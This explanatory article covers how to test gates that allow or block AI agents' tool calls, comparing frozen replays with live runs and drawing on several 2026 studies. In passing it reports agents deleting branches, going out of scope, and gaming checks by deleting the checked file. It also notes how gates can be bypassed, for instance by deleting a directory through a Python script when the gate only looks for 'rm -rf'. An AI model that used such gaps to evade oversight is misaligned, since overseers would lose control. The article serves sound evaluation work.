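# Frozen tests and live runs of AI agent gates: what each can establish

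## Gates, agents and the ways to test a gate

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It can run shell commands, edit files, query a database or send email, and it works through a task in many small steps, often without human approval between them. A gate is a check between the model and the tools. It reads each action the agent proposes and the current state, then allows or blocks the action before it runs.

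Developers build gates because agents sometimes do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the gate in the company's coding agent, lists incidents from an internal log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote code branches. In another, an agent attempted migrations against a production database. Auto mode is now the default on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

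Anyone installing a gate can test it beforehand in two ways. A frozen test presents the gate with situations fixed in advance, with no agent running. In a live run, which takes more resources, the tester runs an agent behind the gate and watches what happens. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for assessing changes to deployed agents, gives a practical reason for starting with frozen tests. The logs of past runs are already available, whereas a live trial exposes users to the risk being assessed. But frozen tests leave some questions about a gate unanswered, however many cases the tester uses.

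### The agent loop

Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeJudge*, a study of gates for agents that do penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems), write the loop out as an algorithm. In words it goes like this:

1. The model reads the history, which holds the user's request and every earlier tool call with its output.
2. The model proposes a tool call, for instance a command that deletes a database table.
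3. The gate reads the proposed call, plus as much of the history as its designer passes on, and returns a verdict: allow or block.
4. After an allow, the program around the model executes the call, the environment changes, and the call and its output join the history. After a block, the call does not run and the program notifies the model.
5. The model reads the updated history and proposes its next call.

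The loop ends when the model gives a final answer without calling a tool. *MCPMark* (2025) uses this stopping rule. It is a benchmark for agents that use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software.

In the log of an agent without a gate, every proposed call is also an executed call. When there is a gate, a proposed call may not be executed, as *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) points out. The same paper separates three viewpoints that testers can easily confuse. The agent chooses an action based on the text it has produced and received so far. The gate receives that text and the proposed action before the action runs. An assessor sees the completed log, perhaps with notes on the task that the agent never received. A tester who gives the gate the assessor's view is therefore testing a gate with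 more information than it will have in use.

Real gates often receive less information than the agent does. Anthropic's classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tools' outputs, so that the agent's arguments and hostile text in web pages cannot reach it.

### Rules and judges

Some gates are ordinary code. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, built four of them for a simulated airline's customer-service agent. Each takes the tool's name, the call's arguments and the database's state, and returns "allow" or "reject". One checks fare, timing, insurance and flown segments to decide whether a passenger may cancel a booking. The gate writes nothing and calls no model, so the same input always gives the same verdict. Anthropic's reference page for Claude Code hooks (user-written checks that run at set points in a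 session) gives a cruder example, a script that denies any shell command containing "rm -rf", the Unix command for deleting a directory and everything in it.

Even for a simple rule, what happens when the check itself fails matters for testing. If one of the airline gates crashes, the call goes ahead. By default, a Claude Code hook that crashes or times out usually lets the action through too, and a hook with a mistyped file path never runs. A tester who calls the rule directly, outside the product, will not notice any of this.

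Other gates use a model as judge. Caldwell and colleagues argue that penetration testing needs one because the client's request determines what is allowed, and no list written in advance covers every engagement. The same scan can be legitimate against one host and out of bounds against another. Because a model's output can vary, a judge can give different verdicts on the same input. *StepGuard* (2026), which trains a model to judge individual steps, reduces this variation in its static tests by always taking the most probable output. Zhao and colleagues caution that the way a server batches requests can still change a model's output.

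Products mix the two. In Claude Code's auto mode, a fixed list allows tools that cannot modify anything, such as file reads, and edits inside the project directory pass without review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

Some defences of this kind are not gates. *SafeMCP* (2026) describes a system that removes dangerous tools from the agent's options before the agent chooses, so there is no proposed action to judge. Ray's definition of a gate in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) includes gates that substitute a different action, but Ray's statistical results assume a gate that only allows or blocks.

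### After a block

When a stopping gate blocks an action, it ends the run, whereas a retry gate refuses the action and lets the agent continue. A single setting can determine which kind a gate is. The *Guardrails* documentation for OpenAI's agent-building toolkit describes a check on tool calls that can allow a call, reject it with a message, or throw an error that halts the run. Anthropic has offered a similar choice in Claude Code, where a hook can refuse one call and send feedback to the model, or stop the agent.

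So two gates can return exactly the same verdicts and still have very different effects on the agent's work.

Many retry gates limit how many times the agent can try again. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer's interface, returns the gate's feedback to the agent, which proposes a revised action from the same state. If the gate approves nothing within a set budget, the episode ends and counts as unsuccessful. Anthropic's auto mode stops the model after three denials in a row or twenty in total, then turns to the human, or terminates the process if no human is attached. Anthropic says it allows these retries so that a mistaken block leads to one retry instead of ending the session.

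### Five tests

Tests of a gate differ in how much of the loop can respond to the gate's verdict. The table lists the tests in order, starting with those where the least can respond.

| Test | What stays fixed | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic input | States and proposed actions, which the tester wrote or generated | The gate's verdicts |
| Logged replay | States and proposed actions, which come from recorded runs | The gate's verdicts |
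| One fresh model decision | The history up to one step, including any refusal the tester puts there | The model's next proposal and the verdict on it |
| Restored-state run | Everything up to a saved point of an earlier run | Every later action, verdict and tool result |
| Full live run | The task, the starting state, the model, the tools and the gate | Everything that happens from the first step on |

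*Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives a clear example of a synthetic-input test. The researchers converted six handwritten plans and eight plans generated beforehand by a language model into fixed sequences of calls, then ran the same sequences with and without the gate. The file server was real, so the test does check that blocked calls never reach it. However, no model was running during the test, so the plans could not change in response to a block.

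Logged replay tests a gate on actions that agents actually proposed instead of invented ones. Caldwell and colleagues collected 4,897 tool calls from 100 recorded runs, had professional penetration testers label each call as in or out of scope, and asked candidate judges for a verdict on each. This method scores each call separately. Zhao and colleagues instead follow each recorded run up to the first deviation, the first step at which the new gate would decide differently from the gate used when the log was made. The new gate would have interrupted the run there, so the later calls in the log might never have come up.

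Replay in this sense involves no new behaviour from the agent. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) replayed 336 archived runs under two rules for when a session should end, without calling the model again. *VST* (2026), which describes a system of communicating agents, explains that replay has to mean rebuilding a run from its log, because calling the same models again would not reproduce their earlier outputs.

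The middle test lets the model answer once. The tester takes a history up to some step, perhaps adds a refusal, and asks the model what it would do next. *EMBGuard* (2026), on agents that act in physical settings, does something close to this: it first scores the guard on each step of an annotated run, then puts an agent in the loop at the one step labelled as risky. Zhao and colleagues used fresh decisions to find out whether old logs could stand in for a new model. They reran the new model at logged inputs and it reproduced none of 99 recorded runs, while the original model reproduced them all. A fresh decision can show that a model would act differently at a given point, but not what would happen afterward.

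In a restored-state run, the tester saves the environment partway through a run, restores it later, and lets the model continue from there. Zhao and colleagues saved their sandbox (an isolated computing environment) before every step that a monitoring model had scored as high-risk, so they could later restart just before a block, even if they had not yet chosen the gate when they saved. The method depends on the restored files, the model's context and its remaining budget matching the original. *The Replay Gap* (2026) checked predictions made from logs alone by using a related design, in which runs branch when a second model takes over partway.

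A full live run starts the task from the beginning. *MCPMark* sets up a defined initial state, lets the agent work, checks the final state with a script and then resets the environment. To measure a gate's effect, the tester does full live runs with and without the gate. Reddy and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks five times under each condition, using the same code. Another model played the customer, so the customer's replies could vary too.

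### What "frozen" means

Synthetic-input tests and logged replays are both frozen tests: the tester fixes the gate's inputs in advance, and no agent acts on the gate's verdicts. The gate itself may still be a model that runs during the test.

Researchers also use "frozen" in other senses. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026) has frozen source data and a frozen evaluator, which rescores stored runs without running the model again. Zhao and colleagues froze their predictions, committing to them before reading the live results. Readers are most likely to confuse frozen tests with frozen weights. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they are frozen once training has stopped. An agent with frozen weights can still take part in a valid live run, because its behaviour also depends on the text in front of it, and a refusal changes that text.

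The term "live" needs the same care. The file-server test above was a frozen test, even though its paper describes the tool boundary it ran against as live.

### Three questions about a block

Someone who asks whether a gate works may want to know whether it blocks a particular action, what the agent does after the block, or whether the block changes a later run.

A frozen test directly addresses the gate's verdict, which is whether it blocks or allows an action. The gate errs when it allows an action that breaks the policy (a miss) or blocks one that complies (a false block). Ray treats each verdict as a one-step decision problem, separate from the case where blocking changes what the agent proposes next.

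When a stopping gate blocks an action, the run ends, so the agent does nothing more. When a retry gate blocks an action, the agent's next step depends on the model. It may find a safe route, give up, or try the same thing in other words. Anthropic reports error rates for its classifier on 10,000 recorded tool calls, 52 recorded cases of overreach and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but these rates measure only the classifier's verdicts. The company also writes that after a mistaken block the agent "usually finds an alternative path", but its post gives no figure for this.

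A block can change a later run only if something carries information from one run to the next, such as the agent's memory, a file of rules, the state of the environment or the gate's own state. Benchmarks deliberately reset some of these between runs so that the runs are comparable. A thousand live runs that each start clean can therefore measure the agent's response to blocks very well but provide no information about second-run effects, which are changes in the agent's behaviour in one run caused by an event in an earlier one.

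### A thousand logged runs

In an invented example, a company has a log of 1,000 runs of its coding agent, all made without a gate. In each of 100 runs, the agent carried out one forbidden database deletion. The other 900 runs are clean, meaning they contain no forbidden action. The company then writes a gate and replays it on the log. The gate blocks 90 of the 100 deletions and also blocks at least one action in 45 of the clean runs.

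| | Gate blocks something | Gate blocks nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a forbidden deletion | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean runs | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All runs | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that in the 90 runs the deletion is the first thing the gate blocks and no harm occurs before any block. Real logs often can't confirm the second assumption, because they record only whether harm occurred in a run, not whether it came before or after the step at which the gate would have acted.

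Running without a gate is equivalent to running with one that allows everything, so in each of the 135 runs the first deviation is the first block. The other 865 runs contain no deviation. These counts are the same for a stopping gate and a retry gate. With a stopping gate, the 90 runs end before the deletion and the 45 clean runs end with their work unfinished. With a retry gate, the agent would continue in all 135 runs and might reach a safe solution or make the same deletion through a different command. The log has no record of either outcome because no gate ever blocked this agent. For the same reason, the log contains no run that comes after a blocked one.

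## What a frozen test shows about blocking

When the company in the example replays its 1,000 runs, it uses the gate as a function that takes a state and a proposed action and returns a verdict. In Ray's formal version, the state is the list of actions the agent has executed so far, and a gate that relies on model judges also receives their scores. A test case therefore consists of a state, an action and the verdict the gate should return.

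Ray's history includes only executed actions, because a blocked action has no outside effect. A gate that reads only this history cannot distinguish the first attempt at a forbidden payment from the fifth. Claude Code's auto mode does count blocked actions, so a frozen test of its limit on blocked actions has to include the count in the state.

### Verdicts, versions and speed

If a gate is written as ordinary code, one call shows its verdict on one case, and that verdict holds until someone changes the code. One of Ray's example policies forbids a payments assistant from sending any recipient more than a fixed sum per day. If the cap is $1,000, the tester can write a history with $900 already sent, then propose $100 in one test and $101 in another. Further cases can show whether the total resets at midnight and whether a payment to one recipient counts toward another's cap. An agent might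 go through many live runs without producing any of these exact amounts and times.

Boundary cases like these can account for most of a gate's blocks. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) let a language model choose purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. The gate copies the simulated plant, runs the copy 30 minutes ahead under the proposed targets, and blocks the proposal if the copy breaks any of nine limits. The column's required purity coincided exactly with one of those limits. Rounding errors of about 10⁻⁸ were enough to trigger a block, so Rosenthal added a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ partway through the evaluation. Even with the tolerance, 534 of the gate's 590 blocks came from this overlap between the specification and a limit. At one operating point the gate blocked the first proposal in all 50 runs,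 and that proposal was the specification itself, so a single frozen case is enough to expose the problem.

Frozen cases also show what a change to the gate improves or worsens. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a gate that stops coding agents from making calls that cannot work, such as running a file that does not exist. They ran three versions of it on the same 2,508 recorded actions. The default version checks the modules that a script imports directly, while the most thorough one follows those imports two levels further. The deeper search caught 8 more bad calls, raised 11 more false alarms, and increased the 95th-percentile checking time from 307 to 823 milliseconds. Because every version checked the same actions, these differences come from the gate and not from changes in the agent's behavior.

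The same replay measures speed. The default version took 1.5 milliseconds on the median action and 11.7 seconds on the slowest. Three model judges that Shan and colleagues tried on the same actions had median times between 14.5 and 17.7 seconds, a long wait if it comes before every step.

To save money, Caldwell and colleagues asked each model judge for only one verdict per call, so they report error rates without estimating how much a judge's verdicts vary on the same call.

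### Calls that never reach the gate

A tester who calls the gate directly skips the code that decides when to call it. Anthropic says that Claude Code's auto mode applies the user's own permission rules before the classifier, except for very broad allow rules. A call that a narrower rule permits may therefore run without the classifier checking it, however accurate the classifier is. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test on 128 ambiguous permission scenarios that found an 81% miss rate and many risky file edits that never reached the classifier.

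Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, found gaps of this kind in their own work. Their system makes an agent repeat a task until a separate check accepts the result. Six times they found a limit that they had openly declared but not enforced anywhere. In a later audit, agents that had not written the code found a test of a platform's installation policy that queried a stand-in instead of the platform.

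To test the connection itself, a tester can send scripted calls through the entry point the agent uses and confirm that the blocked ones changed nothing. A tester can also check the records of real runs, where every executed call should have an allow verdict logged before it. Bhardwaj and colleagues build a similar requirement into their system, where a step counts as finished only once its gate's verdict is in an append-only log. An outsider can verify this from the run's files alone.

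### Miss and false-block rates

The miss rate is the share of policy-breaking actions that the gate lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of complying actions that it blocks. In the example, the gate let through 10 of the 100 forbidden deletions, a miss rate of 10% (95% confidence interval about 5% to 18%). It blocked something in 45 of the 900 clean runs, a false-block rate of 5% (95% confidence interval about 4% to 7%). Both rates are measured on actions the agent proposed with no gate in place, and Ray proves that such rates need not determine how the gate performs once refusals change the agent's proposals.

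The example counts runs, but many studies count single calls, which makes the figures look much smaller. besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* gives per-call results from Anthropic's tests of its auto-mode classifier: a 0.4% false-block rate on real requests, and miss rates of 17% on recorded overreach and 5.7% on synthetic data leaks. If errors were independent, a 0.4% rate would put at least one false block in about a third of 100-call sessions. Errors probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the real share is likely lower, but a developer would still notice false blocks far more than "0.4%" suggests.

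The 17% miss rate is also the least certain of the three figures. It comes from 9 misses in 52 cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 30%. The estimate from the 1,000 synthetic leaks is more precise, but it covers a different kind of action, so it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about overreach.

The frequency of violations affects a gate's precision (the share of its blocks that are correct) but not either error rate, as long as the violations and the complying actions stay similar in kind. In the example, precision is 90 out of 135, or two thirds. If only 10 runs in 1,000 contained a forbidden deletion, the same gate would stop about 9 of them and interrupt about 50 clean runs, so only 15% of its blocks would be correct. For this reason, Caldwell and colleagues kept the natural proportion of violations in their sample, which was 7.7% of calls on tasks they had designed to tempt agents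 out of scope. They warn that precision will shift wherever violations are rarer or more common.

The false-block rate also depends on which complying actions are tested. Shan and colleagues collected their test actions by searching failed runs for error messages, so even the calls that their gate should have allowed had mostly gone wrong in some way. The gate flagged 64 of those 1,107 calls, a false-block rate of 5.8%. In an earlier sample of theirs, about 8% of calls were ones the gate should stop. Together, these rates suggest that only half of the gate's warnings would be correct in ordinary use. But when they ran the gate alongside a working agent and logged its warnings without blocking anything, 46 of 50 warnings were correct. The most likely explanation is that most ordinary calls are easier to judge than calls picked for having failed.

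### Setting the threshold

A model judge usually gives a score, and the gate blocks when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. For any fixed amount of information, there is a best achievable trade-off between the two, and no combination of rules using the same information can beat it. Ray takes this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics.

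Ray also ran a static test on 23 judges. The 132 items were short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under attack, rather than full tool calls with their context. Of these, 97 came from ordinary users and 35 had an attacker's goal. To compare judges across all thresholds, Ray used the AUC, which is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen harmless item. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, where guessing gives 0.5. Ray then compared 22 of them with one open model, Gemma-2-9B, which had scored 0.813. None was reliably better, and one of the two statistical checks found a single judge to be worse. With 132 items, the test could typically detect only differences of about 0.10 or more, so it could not have ranked the judges finely.

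Ray next chose thresholds by conformal calibration, which uses known violations to find a threshold guaranteed to keep the average miss rate under a target. With a target of 5%, the resulting thresholds made all 23 judges block everything, because the sample was too small. In its standard form, the method accepts a threshold with k misses among n calibration cases only if (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no higher than the target. Ray calibrated on half of the 35 violations, so n was 17 or 18. The formula then gives more than 5% even with no misses, so a perfect judge would also have had to block everything.

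With a 10% target, the formula allows a threshold only if it misses none of the calibration cases. Under that rule, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of harmless items. With a 20% target, it missed 13.8%, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so Ray does not count the target as met. Someone who needs a low miss rate and a tolerable false-block rate therefore has to collect more violations before concluding anything about the judges. An AUC is not enough to evaluate the judges either, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use.

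### When the gate misses nothing

Testers often report that a gate caught every violation in the test. How much this shows depends on the number of violations. If the true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The exact 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 9.5% for 30 cases, 1.0% for 300, and 0.1% for 3,000. It is roughly 3/n, where n counts only violations. The company's log has 1,000 cases but only 100 violations, so a perfect score on it would still allow a miss rate of up to 3%.

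The cases also have to be separate draws from the population the claim is about. In Rosenthal's 50 runs that ended at the first proposal, the gate's log entries were identical. Counting them as 50 successes would give a bound of 6%, even though the runs had in effect tested the gate on one case 50 times. Three hundred variations on one template have the same weakness.

Bhardwaj and colleagues show how far off the bound can be outside the sampled population. Their gates judge finished work instead of proposed actions, but the statistics are the same. They damaged correct work in known ways, and the gates rejected all 209 damaged versions. The formula gives an upper bound of 1.4%, and their slightly different formula gives 1.8%. They then left the gates unchanged and damaged the work with a new family of edits, and the gates wrongly accepted 23.3% of the damaged versions. The first set of edits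 had guided repairs to the gates until the gates missed none of them, so the 1.8% bound was reasonable only for edits of that kind.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever one person writes both the rule and the test. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that such a test measures only whether the author is consistent. A developer who thinks of deletion as "rm -rf" will write a rule that looks for "rm -rf" and tests that contain it. The gate passes every test, but the agent can still delete the directory with a short Python script.

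They found subtler examples in their own catalogue of checks. One check, meant to catch invented legal citations, built its search pattern from the same list of references it used to verify them, so it never examined a made-up case from a law reporter missing from the list. Other checks passed if the file they were checking was missing, so an agent could pass immediately by deleting it. Altogether they found 47 defective gates that had already passed review and shipped.

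To keep the test separate from the gate, Bhardwaj and colleagues don't let the program that damages the work consult the gate, and an automatic check of the program's source code enforces this. For defects too subtle for mechanical edits, they had five other models write broken versions after reading only a description of the task's purpose. This prevents direct copying between rule and test, but models with similar training may still overlook the same things. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't claim that the errors are statistically independent.

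### Where the labels come from

An error rate also depends on who decided which actions broke the policy. Rosenthal's gate ran live in the simulation, and Rosenthal afterwards went back over the log of all 1,839 proposals it had judged and found a 100% interception rate, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%. But the labels came from the gate's own calculation. For each proposal, the log recorded how far the simulated plant stayed within each of the nine limits. Rosenthal labelled a proposal unsafe if any of those margins was negative beyond the tolerance, which is the same condition that makes the gate block, so a perfect score was practically guaranteed. Rosenthal acknowledges this and calls the exercise "an audit of log consistency rather than an independent oracle".

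The audit could still have found a real bug, such as a recorded violation that the gate failed to block. It could not have found an unsafe proposal that the gate's calculation rated as safe, and the same study contains such proposals. At one operating point, the model tended to drift away from the specification in small steps. Each early step looked safe, with all nine margins positive over the 30-minute forecast, but the danger came from the steps that would follow. In every run, the gate let these early steps through before it began to block, and the 100% figure doesn't count any of them as misses.

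Caldwell and colleagues labeled each call by majority vote of the five penetration testers, who all saw the full history and the agent's reasoning. The testers were unanimous on 88.1% of calls, but only 7.7% of calls were violations, so there were more disputed calls than violations.

Caldwell and colleagues scored each tester against the majority of the other four, to give a comparison for the judges' results. They used F1, which combines precision with the share of violations caught. The testers averaged 0.78, ranging from 0.63 to 0.89, and the best model judge reached 0.66 against the majority label. Some of its "errors" may therefore be calls on which competent people disagree. Reporting the unanimous calls separately would show how many mistakes remain when the right answer is clear.

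Testers can also label a case by how they made it. Bhardwaj and colleagues fix each label before they make the damaging edit, because the edit is designed to break the work. They warn against trying to filter out edits that turn out to be harmless by discarding every edit that passes the existing tests. If the gate is itself a test suite, this removes exactly the cases that the gate misses, and the measured miss rate falls to zero.

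### What the gate gets to read

Two identical actions can deserve different verdicts. Ray isolated this with matched pairs built from 123 AgentDojo task plans. Both members of a pair contain the same tool call and the same instruction, but in one the instruction comes from the user, and in the other it comes from a tool's output, where an attacker could have planted it. Ray measured how often a judge gave the unauthorised member the higher score, counting ties as half. A gate that looks only at the action gets the same input for both members, so its result must be 0.5.

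A judge with 3 billion parameters scored 0.561, barely above the baseline, while one with 7 billion scored 0.967. A frozen test that leaves out where the instruction came from cannot reveal this difference. Ray notes that the pairs do not estimate accuracy in real use, because real cases seldom differ in exactly one respect.

Caldwell and colleagues varied the history more broadly. They gave eight judges the same calls at five levels of context. The first level was a general policy alone. The next three added, in turn, the user's request, the agent's earlier calls, and summaries of those calls' outputs. The fifth was the entire record, including the agent's reasoning. With only the general policy, which doesn't include any client's own limits, the median judge caught 0.5% of violations. Adding the user's request raised the catch rate to between 60% and 94%, depending on the judge.

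Beyond that point, more context did not reliably help. The table gives miss rates and false-block rates for four of the judges, calculated from Caldwell and colleagues' figures.

| Judge | Policy and request: miss / false block | Plus earlier calls: miss / false block | Entire record: miss / false block |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% / 10% | 13% / 7% | 14% / 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% / 13% | 14% / 9% | 16% / 8% |
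| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% / 9% | 57% / 3% | 56% / 3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14% / 13% | 24% / 16% | 37% / 15% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 19% of violations when it read only the request, and 57% when it also read the earlier calls. The best possible gate would never do worse with extra information, because it could ignore it, but real judges can. A team that tested this judge on the request alone and then deployed it with the call history would underestimate its miss rate by a factor of three. A frozen test therefore has to give the judge exactly the text it will receive in use.

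Some of these histories could not occur behind a working gate, because they continue past the first deviation and show the judge a forbidden call that went through. Invented cases can have the same problem. In the payments example, a state with $1,200 already sent cannot arise if the gate has checked every payment against the $1,000 cap, but it can if someone installs the gate in the middle of the day. The case may be worth testing for that reason, but it shouldn't count toward the ordinary error rates.

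A frozen test can also drop outputs that a deployed gate has to handle. Caldwell and colleagues requested 195,880 verdicts and left about 1,400 out of the scores because their program could not read them. A deployed gate would have had to either run or refuse each of those calls.

### Rebuilding the state

Testing a gate that inspects files or databases takes more than the text of a log. Shan and colleagues' gate works in two main steps. It first reads the proposed action and lists what must be true for the action to work, for instance that the file "reproduce.py" exists in the current directory. It then checks each item against the workspace without running anything. A log normally contains the commands but not a copy of the workspace at every step, so Shan and colleagues had to rebuild the workspace for each test action. They started from the original version of the project, replayed the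 agent's earlier edits in order, and stopped just before the action. They hid the action's outcome from the gate.

Rebuilding the workspace was worthwhile because it greatly reduced the number of good calls the gate wrongly flagged. A cruder version of the gate, which listed the same requirements but flagged all of them without looking at the workspace, wrongly flagged 90% of the good calls and missed 2% of the bad ones. With the rebuilt workspace, the gate wrongly flagged 5.8% of the good calls and missed 28% of the bad ones. Most of these misses came from requirements that the gate had failed to extract from the command or the code.

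Some of the gate's errors came from the way the workspace was rebuilt. Replaying edits does not restore files that a command created while it ran, whereas a live workspace would still have contained files from earlier steps. The absence of such files was among the main causes of the gate's 64 false alarms, and missing files also contributed to its misses. Shan and colleagues also removed 167 recorded actions because the conditions in question held in the rebuilt workspace. If the rebuilt copy was wrong in any of these cases, the test left out a real error that the gate would have had trouble finding.

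Stored copies of outside resources raise a related problem. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a framework that can run agents on saved snapshots instead of live sources such as web search. Agents' success on search-heavy tasks differed substantially between matched live and snapshot runs, though they caution that the comparison does not isolate changes in the live sources as the cause. They did not measure gates, but a gate test carries a similar risk. If a gate checks payments against a list of approved recipients, replaying last month's payments against today's list can make a correct verdict look like a mistake. The tester needs the list as it stood when the agent proposed each payment.

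### Dangerous states on demand

A frozen test can present rare and dangerous states as often as the tester likes, which live runs do very badly. If an agent tries to delete a production database once in 10,000 runs, collecting 300 real attempts would take about three million runs. A tester can write 300 cases in a few days, and no database is at risk while the gate judges them.

Unsafe cases in a frozen test need harmless counterparts, because otherwise a gate that blocks everything would score well. The data generator behind *StepGuard* starts from a simulated run that leads up to one unsafe action. It keeps the history before that action and produces two safe continuations, one in which the agent declines and one in which it notices the risk and finishes the task another way. It also writes a harmless task that uses the same tools, so that a guard cannot succeed by treating a tool's name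 as a sign of danger. A language model helps filter out unrealistic cases, but it is still an assumption that the remaining ones resemble what a real agent would do.

Frozen tests are cheap enough to repeat on this scale for many gates at once. Caldwell and colleagues paid about $812 to run eight judges at five levels of context, or less than half a cent per verdict.

Written cases do not show how often an agent will get into such a state, but logs can help estimate this. Suppose the company's 1,000 runs contain no attempt to delete a backup, and its gate blocks all 300 backup deletions a tester has written. By the zero-miss formula, the agent attempts such a deletion in at most 0.3% of runs, and the gate misses at most 1% of attempts. With a stopping gate, a backup is then lost in at most about 3 runs in 100,000. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in the combined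 figure is at least 90%. The calculation assumes that future tasks resemble the logged ones and that the written deletions resemble those the agent would attempt.

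## When a block ends the run, a log can stand in for a live test

A stopping gate leaves a tester very little to predict. Suppose that in one of the company's logged runs the agent reads a ticket, lists the database tables and deletes a protected one. Behind a stopping gate that blocks the deletion, the agent would have read the same ticket and listed the same tables, because the gate allows both calls and the agent has no sign that the gate exists. The run would have ended at the deletion, so the log already contains every action the gate would have let through.

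*SafeMCP* uses this argument to compare guards on ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. The researchers ran their agents on 144 tasks with no guard, then applied most of the guards to the recorded runs. They argue that this is valid for guards that can only stop a run, because "intervention only terminates the same trajectory prefix". They tested their own tool-removing system and RL-Guard, which makes the agent propose again, with a running agent because both change what the agent does next.

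The idea is older than language-model agents. *Sample Efficient Policy Search for Optimal Stopping Domains* (Goel, Dann and Brunskill, 2017) studies problems in which the only decision is when to stop. One record that continues to the end gives a result for every stopping rule, because the tester can cut it off where that rule would have stopped.

The company can therefore try a hundred thresholds on the same 1,000 runs. If one threshold lets through 10 of the logged deletions and a slightly higher one lets through 12, the tester can look up the two runs where they differ. A live test that gave each gate its own runs would need about 43,000 runs per gate for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1.0% and 1.2%. The best of a hundred thresholds on one log will look better than it really is, so the final estimate should come from runs that weren't used to choose it.

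### Runs that agree, stop or continue

Zhao and colleagues turned the argument into a procedure and compared its predictions with live runs. Most of their experiments use the bash setting of ControlArena, where an agent does command-line tasks in a sandbox. ControlArena is a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research. Their main agent, an open model with 14 billion parameters, gets up to 15 steps per run. A smaller model, the monitor, scores each proposed call from 0 to 1 before the call executes, and the stopping gate ends the run at the first score above 0.94.

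The sandbox rules forbid accessing the network, changing files outside two working directories, running destructive commands outside those directories, and trying to gain higher privileges. A program inspects the commands and the file system after each call, and a run counts as harmful if the agent broke any rule. Zhao and colleagues set the gate to allow every call while they made their logs, but they kept the monitor's scores so that they could apply a threshold afterwards.

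Replay then sorts each logged run into one of three groups:

- **Agree:** the new gate makes the same decision as the logged gate at every step.
- **Stop:** the new gate ends the run at the first deviation.
- **Continue:** the new gate departs from the log in a way that lets the agent carry on, for instance by refusing a call and allowing a retry.

The probability of harm under the new gate is the sum of what the three groups contribute:

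P_new(harm) = P_log(agree and harm) + E_log[h × stop] + P_new(continue and harm)

The first term is the share of logged runs that agree and were harmful. These runs would have gone the same way under the new gate, so the tester copies their outcomes from the log. In the second term, "stop" equals 1 for a stopped run and 0 for any other, and h is the probability of harm the tester assigns to the run. E_log averages their product over the whole log. Zhao and colleagues set h to 1 if the agent had already done harm before the stop and to 0 otherwise. They also count every stopped run as a failed task and keep the costs it had already incurred.

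The third term has the subscript "new" because it concerns what agents do after a deviation, which the log does not contain. The open share is the share of runs in this group. When the log comes from a gate that allowed everything and the new gate can intervene only by stopping the run, the open share and the third term are both zero.

In the company's log, 865 of the 1,000 runs agree. Ten of them contain a deletion that the gate misses, so the first term is 10/1,000. The gate stops the other 135 runs, and by the example's assumption none had done harm by then, so the second term is zero. Harm falls from 10% of runs to 1% (95% confidence interval about 0.5% to 1.8%), and the gate cuts 13.5% of runs short. If the log also records which of those 135 runs completed their tasks, the company can count the finished work it would lose. The bash experiments are less informative about lost work than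 about harm, because 87% of the runs in the main test log failed at their task even without a gate.

### Four conditions

Everything except the gate, including the model, the tools, the mix of tasks and the users, must stay as it was when the log was made. A provider breaks this condition if it updates a model without changing its name, because the logged calls then come from a model that is no longer in use. A slow gate can also break it, because a judge like those Shan and colleagues timed could delay a run so long that a login session expires, which didn't happen in the log.

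A log can stand in for a live test only if the agent does not anticipate the gate. If the operator describes the gate in the agent's prompt, the agent may act differently before the gate blocks anything. Zhao and colleagues found that such an announcement changed how often runs ended in a stop. Engineers who know about the gate might also give the agent riskier tasks than the ones in the log.

The tester must be able to rerun both gates on recorded inputs. If the log holds only commands, the tester can't rerun a gate that checks whether a backup exists. A judge whose verdict depends on chance can't be reliably rerun either, unless the log keeps the random seed and the judge always gives the same answer with that seed. When Zhao and colleagues rechecked 3,589 calls from the bash experiments, the monitor returned the logged score for all of them.

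Rules written as code easily meet this condition if the log holds their inputs. *MetaAct* (2026) describes a system that writes such rules for embodied agents (agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings) and replays each one on old runs before adopting it. One check measures how often the rule would have blocked an action in runs that succeeded. Replaying a rule needs no new model calls because the block is directly observable. Advice given to the agent in words has no effect until a model reads it, so testing it means running the model again.

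The evaluator also has to state how much harm is assumed to follow a stop. The usual assumption, that there is none, can be wrong. If a gate stops an agent halfway through moving records from one table to another, both tables may be left unusable. An engineer may also pick up the unfinished task and run the forbidden deletion by hand. A log recorded without stops can't show how often such harm occurs.

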